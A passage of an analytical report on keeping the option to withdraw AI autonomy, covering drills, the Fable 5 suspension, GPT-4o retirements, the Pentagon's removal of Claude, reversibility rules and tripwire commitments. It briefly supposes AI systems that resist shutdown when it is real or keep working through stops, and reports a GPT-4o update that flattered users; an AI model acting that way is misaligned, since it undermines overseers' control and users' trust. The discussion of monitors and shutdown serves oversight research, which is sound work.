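Financial rules come closer. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their important services at least once a year. The largest must also have hired attackers test their live systems at least every three years, without telling most staff. Firms must have exit plans for the technology suppliers that support important services, and must test those plans sufficiently. DORA covers AI systems that support financial services, as Shelby notes. A European bank therefore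 already has some duty to rehearse leaving its AI supplier, although it could comply by rehearsing a move to another one.

British authorities also run exercises for the whole financial sector. The 2024 exercise simulated a failure so bad that the sector would have to shut down completely and restart, according to FF News' *SIMEX 24*. Another, in October 2026, simulated the loss of a global cloud provider. A related test of individual firms is running through 2026, with findings due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page. In the previous round of that test, in 2024, firms modeled the effects of an imagined disruption and discussed them in workshops, so it was closer to a tabletop exercise than to a live drill.

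These exercises now include AI, mostly as a source of danger. The Bank's 2027 stress test will include a scenario involving the most advanced models, and British authorities planned an exercise for December 2026 on coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Earlier in the year, the Bank was simulating AI trading agents that all sell at the same time, as CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reported. These exercises should help against AI-assisted hackers and market panics, but no published exercise on this scale has tested whether a bank's staff could take back work from the bank's own AI.

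In *No AI Fridays*, the programmer lazilyevaluated urges software teams to turn off their AI coding assistants one day a week, mainly to keep their skills. This is the nearest thing to a regular withdrawal drill, though on a much smaller scale. Teams choose the day and don't have to measure the results. A team could turn the practice into a proper drill by recording how much work it finished and how many errors it made, and by occasionally scheduling the AI-free day just before a deadline.

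### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Planned drills are scarce, so real withdrawals have to serve in their place. The largest began on June 11, 2026, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

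Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that kept sending requests to Fable, and the script lost access at 9:59 p.m.

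Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It therefore cut off a model of that scale within about four and a half hours of a binding order, and nine hours after the first deadline call. Some of that time was spent arguing with officials, so the technical work may have taken much less. Customers got almost no notice and, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), no transition period.

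Most users had an easy fallback because Anthropic's other models kept running. Some software companies automatically moved their customers' work to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Others switched to rival AI companies, including cheaper Chinese ones, and some developers found automated jobs frozen halfway through, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). A drill should catch hidden dependencies like these frozen jobs. Someone has to find out which steps a halted agent completed before another model or a person can safely continue.

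Few users seem to have given the work back to people. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the research firm Gartner advised clients that some processes might have to "fail back" to humans if no other model was good enough. It also told them to pause any work that could not tolerate a weaker model, rather than accept the supplier's choice of replacement. For some jobs, people would have been a poor substitute. Axios reported that the payments company Stripe had used Fable in early testing to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months.

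Switching to another model also fails if both are down at the same time. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages that lasted two to three hours, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*. A company that relied on one of these providers, with another as its only fallback, could have lost access to both.

The government's legal authority was disputed from the start. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies can send abroad and can also cover giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States. It notified Anthropic by letter that the company now needed a license. Such a letter takes effect immediately and avoids the usual public rulemaking. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems. One of the rules that Commerce cited concerns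 military intelligence in particular countries, yet the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything, because Fable's users receive answers to their questions and not the model itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), considers the government's theory plausible on its face but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

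The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that if Fable's safeguards failed, people would gain access to Mythos's cyberattack abilities, and that Anthropic had a duty to fix any weakness (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*). Anthropic considered the bypass too minor to justify a recall. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, which made some observers suspect a political motive. At least one company sued over the order on June 23, but the government lifted it a week later.

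On June 26, Commerce let approved organizations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after access ended. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. In Perez's view, existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based reopening.

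Switching back took some work too. Cosmic, which makes software for managing websites, had moved its customers' work to Opus 4.8 during the suspension, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* warned that the work would stay there unless customers moved it back themselves. A drill should include turning the AI back on, since a temporary arrangement can easily become permanent without anyone deciding it should.

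The research firm Forrester judged in *Total Recall* that the disruption to businesses was probably small, because many organizations had tested Fable but most had not had time to build it into their products and services. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* gave a more alarming account, in which many businesses lost tools they relied on for critical work. Forrester's view is more convincing, since any firm that had already moved a critical process to Fable could go back to the model it was using the week before. We should not expect so little disruption if a model is suspended a year after its release. Forrester warned that the next suspension might come later, and advised companies to list every process that depends on one particular model and to test replacements before they need them.

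### Three attempts to withdraw GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew versions of one model three times in less than a year, with very different results. The first time, it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. By its account, some of its testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests and early user ratings looked good. The problem was clear by Sunday, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

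That was about as easy as a withdrawal can be, because the old version had been out of use for only days, few people had come to depend on the new one, and many users wanted it gone.

The second attempt failed. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without warning. GPT-5 worked, and OpenAI considered it a better model, but some people had built their working habits around GPT-4o and others thought of it as a friend. They protested so strongly that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a day later to bring it back for paying subscribers. He soon called the sudden removal a mistake, but free users did not get the model back.

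OpenAI's third attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which could be hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them objected and signed petitions, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Some business customers could keep the model inside their custom assistants until April 3.

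The August removal served as an unplanned drill. It showed that OpenAI had badly underestimated how much users depended on the model. The company then waited until most users had moved on and gave two weeks' notice. The effect of the notice cannot be separated from the effect of having fewer people who cared. All three withdrawals moved users from one AI model to another. If users can force a company to reverse a substitution within a day, a government that wanted to end a popular AI service altogether should expect much stronger opposition.

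### Drills at convenient moments

Organizers usually hold drills at quiet times, with experts standing by and an agreed end time. Real withdrawals may come at the worst time and last for months. A long record of successful drills could therefore make people more confident without making them much safer.

Facebook's experience shows both the value and the limits of rehearsal. The company had long practiced switching off whole data center regions, but it had never rehearsed losing the network that connected its data centers. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected all of them at once, and Facebook's services were down for about six hours. The failure also disabled tools that engineers would normally have used to repair it. The company said the drills still helped with the restart, because staff had practiced bringing services back without overloading them.

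Better drill design can answer part of the objection. An unannounced drill puts people under time pressure, and a drill during the busiest week of the year gives a fairer measure of dependence than one on a holiday.

The length of a real withdrawal is harder to imitate in a drill. In the invented company, people working without the AI answer 3,000 queries a day and leave 7,000 waiting. After a one-day drill, the AI comes back and can work through the backlog, so hardly anyone notices. After two weeks without the AI, the backlog would be 98,000 unless customers gave up. An organization that expects a long withdrawal needs at least one drill long enough for such problems to build up, perhaps a week, and should extrapolate from the results.

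Competition and opposition hardly appear in a drill. A firm doesn't lose its customers to faster rivals in one day, and people who would fight a permanent withdrawal may put up with a test because they know the system is coming back. ChatGPT's users revolted over losing GPT-4o because they thought it was gone for good, and they would probably only have grumbled about a day without it.

A drill also does not require anyone to decide whether to withdraw autonomy for real. Utah's officials could rehearse returning prescription renewals to physicians and still refuse when the medical board next asked them to stop the pilot. But if physicians took back all the renewals for a week and 2% of patients got their drugs late, both sides would know roughly how much disruption a suspension would cause. Without that figure, officials who prefer to continue can always say that stopping would be too disruptive.

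Drills are worst at imitating an AI system that does not cooperate. A system that accepts shutdown in a test might behave differently if it could tell the shutdown was real. Operators should therefore rehearse methods that do not depend on its cooperation, such as revoking its passwords and cutting its network connection from outside. Repeated drills could also teach a system that learns from experience to keep working through a stop, like the delivery agents in Han and Boyle's example, especially if its operators reward it for finishing on time. After each drill, operators should check that the system really stopped, as well as whether people managed without it.

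## The case for limiting how deeply AI is built in

Supporters of limiting how deeply AI is built in argue that the limits have to come first, because choices made during installation largely determine how hard it will be to withdraw the system. These choices include which records the system can change, which older tools to retire and which supplier to use. A withdrawal drill measures how much an organization would have to undo, but by then most of it is already in place. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and with little disruption partly because customers had had only three days to build on it.

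The earlier formula for the value of the option to withdraw gives a rough estimate of how much convenience is worth giving up to limit integration. In the first worked example, the option was worth 0.05 × 0.8 × (1,000 − 100) = 36 before upkeep. Suppose deeper integration raises the loss from withdrawing the system from 100 to 600 and halves the chance that withdrawal works. The option is then worth 0.05 × 0.4 × (1,000 − 600) = 8, so deeper integration is worthwhile only if its benefit is greater than the 28 lost.

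If the loss from leaving a bad system in place is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the same step costs 208. With these invented numbers, a company should accept a lot of AI integration in routine work but very little where failure could be catastrophic.

### Bans, caps, interfaces and exit plans

The strictest limit is to ban AI from a function altogether. The standard example is the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep under human control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Under a ban, people keep doing the job, so there is no AI autonomy to withdraw, but they give up whatever AI would have done better.

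A milder limit caps how much of an organization's work can depend on one supplier. If two suppliers share the work equally and one disappears, the other must double its load. With four, the remaining three each take on only a third more. But every extra supplier means another contract, another security review and more training, so a small firm might reasonably stop at two.

An organization can replace a supplier more easily if its programs never deal with a particular model directly. Programmers can write an interface, a layer of software that passes each request to whichever model the organization currently uses and returns the answer in a standard form. They can then change models by changing only that layer. Shelby also advises firms that may need to switch suppliers to avoid features that only one supplier offers. Switching can still be difficult with an interface, because staff will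 have tuned their instructions to one model and learned when to distrust it.

An exit plan describes how an organization would stop using an AI system. It should list everything that uses the system, what would replace it in each place, who must approve the replacement and how long that takes. This list is hard to make because AI often enters an organization inside another company's product, or because one team built it into its own work. Shelby warns that such systems may never appear in the organization's register of what each service relies on.

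### Shelby's matrix

Few organizations have the resources to apply every limit to every AI system. Shelby's criticality-substitutability matrix helps them decide which limits to apply where. It combines his three classes of AI system (substitutable, degradable and irreducible) with how badly an AI failure would disrupt an important service.

| Tier | AI system | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Plan an exit, inform the board, work to make it replaceable |
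| 2 | Critical, but substitutable or degradable | Set a limit on disruption and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Less critical, but irreducible | Contain it, and watch for critical services starting to use it |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

One of Shelby's examples is a financial firm that uses a single outside model for its customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. If none of these uses is critical by itself and the firm could find another model for each, they all belong in Tier 4, and the firm does little about them.

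If a firm relies on one supplier for several uses of AI and that supplier fails, the firm loses all of them on the same day. Staff who would have covered for the assistant may be busy reading documents that AI used to read. Shelby therefore tells firms to assess the supplier as well as each use, since the uses are probably critical when taken together. The dependence belongs in Tier 1 if the firm's software works only with that supplier, but it falls to Tier 2 if the firm has built an interface and tested a second supplier behind it.

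The tiers depend on judgment, and Shelby acknowledges that he has not calibrated the boundaries between them. A single firm also cannot see how many of its competitors rely on the same model. If they all plan to switch to the same second supplier, that supplier may not have enough capacity for them.

### Shutdown as a design requirement

Safety engineers turn this kind of worry into a requirement by listing the losses nobody would accept, identifying the states of a system that could lead to them, and requiring the system to stay out of those states. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied this method to an AI agent that writes code inside a generic AI company. One of the eight dangerous states they identified was a deployment that people could no longer safely roll back or shut down because other things depended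 on it.

The resulting requirement has three parts. No technical or operational dependency may prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any point. If one appears anyway, the company must detect it and restore its ability to shut the agent down before the agent takes any more actions that matter for safety. If the company has already suffered losses because it could not stop the agent, it must stop the agent some other way, such as by cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials, and redesign the deployment before using it again.

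Carlucci and colleagues also list ways a shutdown can go wrong. An agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops. It may have locked a file or database that other systems need. Or it may be shut down after deleting the old version of something but before writing the new one.

The second part of the requirement is probably the most useful, because it makes losing a shutdown route a reason to pause, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. It is also demanding, because someone has to keep checking for new dependencies. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and had no operating data, so they cannot say whether any AI company meets the requirement.

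### Actions that people can reverse

Organizations can also limit which actions an agent takes alone, based on whether anyone could reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
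| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone |

An action counts as R1 only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An edit to a private file can meet these conditions, but an email to a customer can't, because the customer still knows what it said after the sender deletes their own copy.

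Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through a common connection standard. They put 115 of the 203 tools that change something in class R4. The labels are drafts and probably too lenient. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 labels with AI assistance. He agreed with 75 but wanted a stricter class for 67 and a looser one for six.

Their tests also show how an action can become harder to reverse over time. An agent edited a file, and then someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake, but in all four versions of the test it also erased the other person's work. Merging the changes instead kept both people's legitimate text, but a person had to decide what to do when the edits overlapped. An agent may therefore make a thousand reversible changes that become hard to reverse once other people have built on them.

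Approval rules also slow agents down. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without asking a person for approval. The rules would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes data, would have paused it in 18. The rules would have caught the other 11 only because they treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

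A delay before an action becomes final can replace some of these approvals. An organization can hold an agent's payments or messages for a fixed time, during which anyone with authority can cancel them. Suppose an agent that makes 200 payments an hour starts getting every one wrong, and nobody notices for 45 minutes. Without a hold, 150 faulty payments would have gone out by then. A 30-minute hold would reduce that to 50, and staff could cancel the other 100.

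The hold has to be longer than people take to notice a problem and respond. Carlucci and colleagues similarly call for slowing an agent down, or buffering its outputs, whenever it works faster than its overseers can intervene. They estimate from companies' published descriptions that suspicious activity takes about half an hour to reach a human reviewer, so a ten-minute hold would achieve little at those companies. Utah's prescription renewals could probably wait several hours, but delay is no help with a system that can't wait at all, such as one that balances a power grid.

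### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has provided the best test so far of withdrawing AI after integrating it deeply. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and military staff soon used Claude to search intelligence, plan operations and write software. Claude also became part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps analysts sort intelligence and identify targets.

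Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "a seamless transition", according to Ma's *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military used Claude in the war.

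On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no workable alternative.

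Forecasts of the difficulty varied widely. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, expected minimal disruption because other companies' models were arriving and staff would use them in much the same way, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit*. In a Reuters report carried by Military Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the defense contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. A source close to Palantir said swapping the models themselves was simple, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

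The models were easier to replace than what had been built with them. Palantir had used Claude to build many of Maven's instructions and automated sequences of tasks, and one source told Reuters that the company would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Staff in some offices went back to querying data by hand in Excel. The department also told contractors to find out how much they relied on Anthropic, which an exit plan would have recorded before the order.

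Some people delayed the change. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

The courts gave them reasons to wait. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on March 26. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel measure while it considered the case. On August 27, Lin found in the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

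The Washington court voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. This ruling and the one in Lin's case conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different laws. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the same kind of risk from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

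Accounts of the final months differ. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's statement on September 10 that about 90% of the move was complete and all the Maven work had moved months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, blamed the slow removal on Claude's deep integration with Maven. Maven's main functions may have moved early while some analysts kept using Claude, but the department has not explained the discrepancy or why it missed its first deadline. In October it told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

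The removal therefore took a little over seven months, much less than Saunders had estimated, but it was far from smooth. It went faster than it might have because the department had already invited in other AI companies and had OpenAI's model running within weeks of the order. Michael later called relying on one model a mistake. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the aerospace company Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. The forecast came from a company with an interest in reassuring its customer, but it fits the argument for caps.

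The case is much weaker as a test of returning work to people. Apart from the spreadsheets, the military mostly replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred them. Claude also had little autonomy to withdraw. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, with no connection to weapons. She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. If replacing an advisory tool with close substitutes takes seven months in wartime, returning an autonomous system's work to people would probably take longer.

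### Competition and exceptions

The same department shows why limits on integration are hard to keep. GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, is not deeply integrated. One official told Vincent that users could not build agents on it or connect it to their email. The official, who paid for Claude at home, said that tasks taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes there. This is one person's estimate, but a gap even a quarter as large would put heavy pressure on any organization whose competitors had no such limits. The official expected the department to close the gap eventually.

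A regulator can relieve this competitive pressure by imposing the same limit on every firm in a market. If all banks must keep exit plans, for example, no bank loses customers to another by keeping one. But foreign competitors may still escape the rule, and no regulator has authority over rival armies.

Exceptions can also remove a limit without anyone deciding to abolish it. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen in an AI company. Staff grant an agent extra permissions for one urgent task and leave them in place. They drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers check more code in the same amount of time. Each decision is sensible, but the same desire for speed motivates them all, so the safeguards weaken together. Meanwhile, people come to judge the agent's later work against its own earlier code and tests.

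Carlucci and colleagues also found that AI companies' published safety rules specify who can approve a model's temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but not who can restrict that use afterward. Companies may have assigned that job privately. They recommend that auditors see the number and age of these exceptions, which seems an easy way to notice when temporary use is becoming long-term. An expiry date on each exception would be a stronger safeguard.

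Replaceable interfaces and caps on suppliers may speed up the loss of human skill. A company that can switch among three AI suppliers has less reason to fear an outage, and so less reason to keep people who can do the work. A cap on AI's total share of the work would avoid this. The hypothetical company that receives 10,000 queries a day could limit its AI to 7,000. It would then need 60 people to answer the other 3,000 every day, instead of having 20 who answer queries daily and 40 who are out of practice. The company would lose the other work those 40 people do, and few companies would accept such a cap voluntarily.

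### How firm the military bans are

Bans on AI in particular functions avoid the problem of lost skill, as long as they are kept. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons covers the decision to use them, but it leaves room for AI in the warning systems and intelligence reports on which a president would base that decision. The agreement is also easy to keep, since leaders gain little from delegating a nuclear launch and have their own reasons not to. Its survival so far is therefore weak evidence that governments would respect a ban that required them to give up a military advantage.

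Talks in 2026 produced a broader but vaguer commitment. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a phrase that leaves open what counts as major. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

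The US-China agreement on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two countries had agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification either, according to War on the Rocks. They may still reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but they would not stop a government that wanted to give AI more autonomy.

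Even a government that kept the promise could lose much of what the promise protects. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News during the war with Iran that the US military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with a person still involved.

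That is one target every 86 seconds if spread evenly over 24 hours. Many people presumably share the work, so each may have much longer, but AI was doing analysis that used to take days. If the military had to withdraw the AI, those people could approve targets at that rate only by skipping most of the analysis. A rule that a person must be involved permits this degree of dependence. To preserve the option to withdraw, the rule would also have to require enough people who can do the analysis themselves and a pace slow enough for them to do it.

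## The case for triggers fixed in advance

Trained staff, drills and exit plans make it possible to withdraw an AI system's autonomy, but somebody still has to decide to do it. Utah's officials had full authority to suspend Doctronic's pilot in April 2026, but concluded that nothing had yet happened to justify it. Supporters of tripwires want people to decide in advance what would justify withdrawing a system's autonomy. Before a system is in use, stopping it costs no revenue and the rivals who might overtake it are hypothetical, so its owners can say fairly honestly what they would consider too dangerous. Once they have customers and investors to lose, the same people can usually find a reason to dismiss a particular warning.

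Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready.

People can accept such a commitment without agreeing on how near the danger is. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year will expect the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away will expect to need little more than testing until then. The commitment also gives a company's security staff a target to plan for. If companies can release their strongest models only with strong safeguards, they have a reason to compete at building better safeguards.

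### The parts of a tripwire

A complete tripwire needs a measure, a threshold, a judge, a required action and a penalty for ignoring the tripwire. Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The measure is the novice's chance of success with the model's help, and the threshold might be a 10% chance of producing and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.

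If a model crosses that threshold, its developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such help. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

Measuring how close a model is to the threshold is hard because researchers can't ask novices to build a weapon. They can approximate that experiment by giving volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the AI in a chat to find out where advice helps most. But in 2024 most tests were much easier, such as sets of biology questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

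Developers therefore need to act some way before the threshold, which Karnofsky calls leaving a buffer. A rough rule is that the buffer must cover the progress AI makes before the next test and while engineers build the safeguards:

buffer ≥ *g* × (*t* + *s*)

Here *g* is progress in points per month on a test, *t* is the number of months between tests and *s* is the number of months the safeguards take to build. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 80, models gain 3 points a month, the company tests every two months and the safeguards take four months. The buffer is 3 × 6 = 18 points, so the company should act at 62. If progress doubles in speed, it should act at 44. If it leaves its trigger at 62, models will reach 80 before the safeguards are ready.

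Karnofsky says less about who would judge compliance and what the penalty would be for breaking a commitment. He suggests that boards, employees and outside auditors could check a company's decisions at first, and that regulators should eventually enforce its commitments. He does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also accepts that early commitments might need an escape clause letting a company abandon its promise if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model.

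### Delaying a model and withdrawing one

A trigger that delays a new model is easier to obey than one that withdraws autonomy from a model in use. The developer loses time and money during a delay, but no hospital or bank depends on the model yet. Most company commitments are about delaying new models. Perez found almost nothing in the leading companies' frameworks about models already in use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) fits that finding. It applies to new or updated deployments that might reach a threshold, including major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. If a released model's safeguards turn out to be weaker than expected, the company promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the framework does not specify any result of that review that would oblige the company to withdraw the model. Yet the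 framework treats every test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. A model could therefore cross a threshold months after its release.

Anthropic does somewhat more to examine models in use. It now publishes a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. These reports give the company a regular chance to notice that a released model has become too dangerous, but they do not oblige it to act.

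The clearest tripwire on running AI systems is one OpenAI applies to its own research. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automatic detectors watch advanced models using tools during training or testing. The detectors pass suspicious behavior to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely breach of an important security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

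Under that rule, OpenAI's staff need a reason to continue, whereas Utah's officials needed a reason to stop. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. It is also slow compared with an AI agent. The company aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes, so an agent could act for an hour before anyone paused it.

OpenAI has since extended a similar monitor to customers who use its Astra model. When the monitor intervenes, a task run through a customer's own software stops, while people using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and let the task continue, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Each stop withdraws autonomy for only one task, and OpenAI gives no number of stopped tasks that would lead it to withdraw the model from everyone.

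### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took that as a promise to pause if the measures were not ready. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained that commitment.

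The first of the company's two main reasons was competition. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It now recommends many of the stronger safeguards for the whole industry and will try to promote them, but it will not necessarily adopt them alone.

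The second reason was that the pledge discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could commit Anthropic to very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy, explained this pressure in his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that it had always been free to revise the policy.

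A simple comparison shows how the pressure works. Let *K* be the cost of declaring a threshold crossed, *d* the chance that outsiders would discover an undeclared crossing, and *F* the damage to the company if they did. Silence is cheaper whenever

*K* > *d* × *F*

Suppose that declaring a tripwire crossed leads to a six-month pause costing 500, while staying silent carries a 20% chance of discovery, which would do 1,000 in damage. Silence then costs 200 on average, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet. If the pause cost only 100, it would declare. Few people would make this calculation openly, but when a measure is vague, staff can sincerely decide that the evidence falls just short. A longer pause therefore makes a tripwire less likely to fire, unless better auditing raises the chance of discovery (*d*) or a legal penalty raises the damage (*F*).

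Williams and Freund at first disliked the change. They thought a real pause would have shown governments that Anthropic believed the danger was serious, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying going ahead would not have the same effect. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker pledge without the extra reporting. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

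Williams and Freund ended up more favorable, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. The old policy already had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy extended it to cases where any rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund would rather have a company admit that it won't pause than retain a promise it plans to escape.

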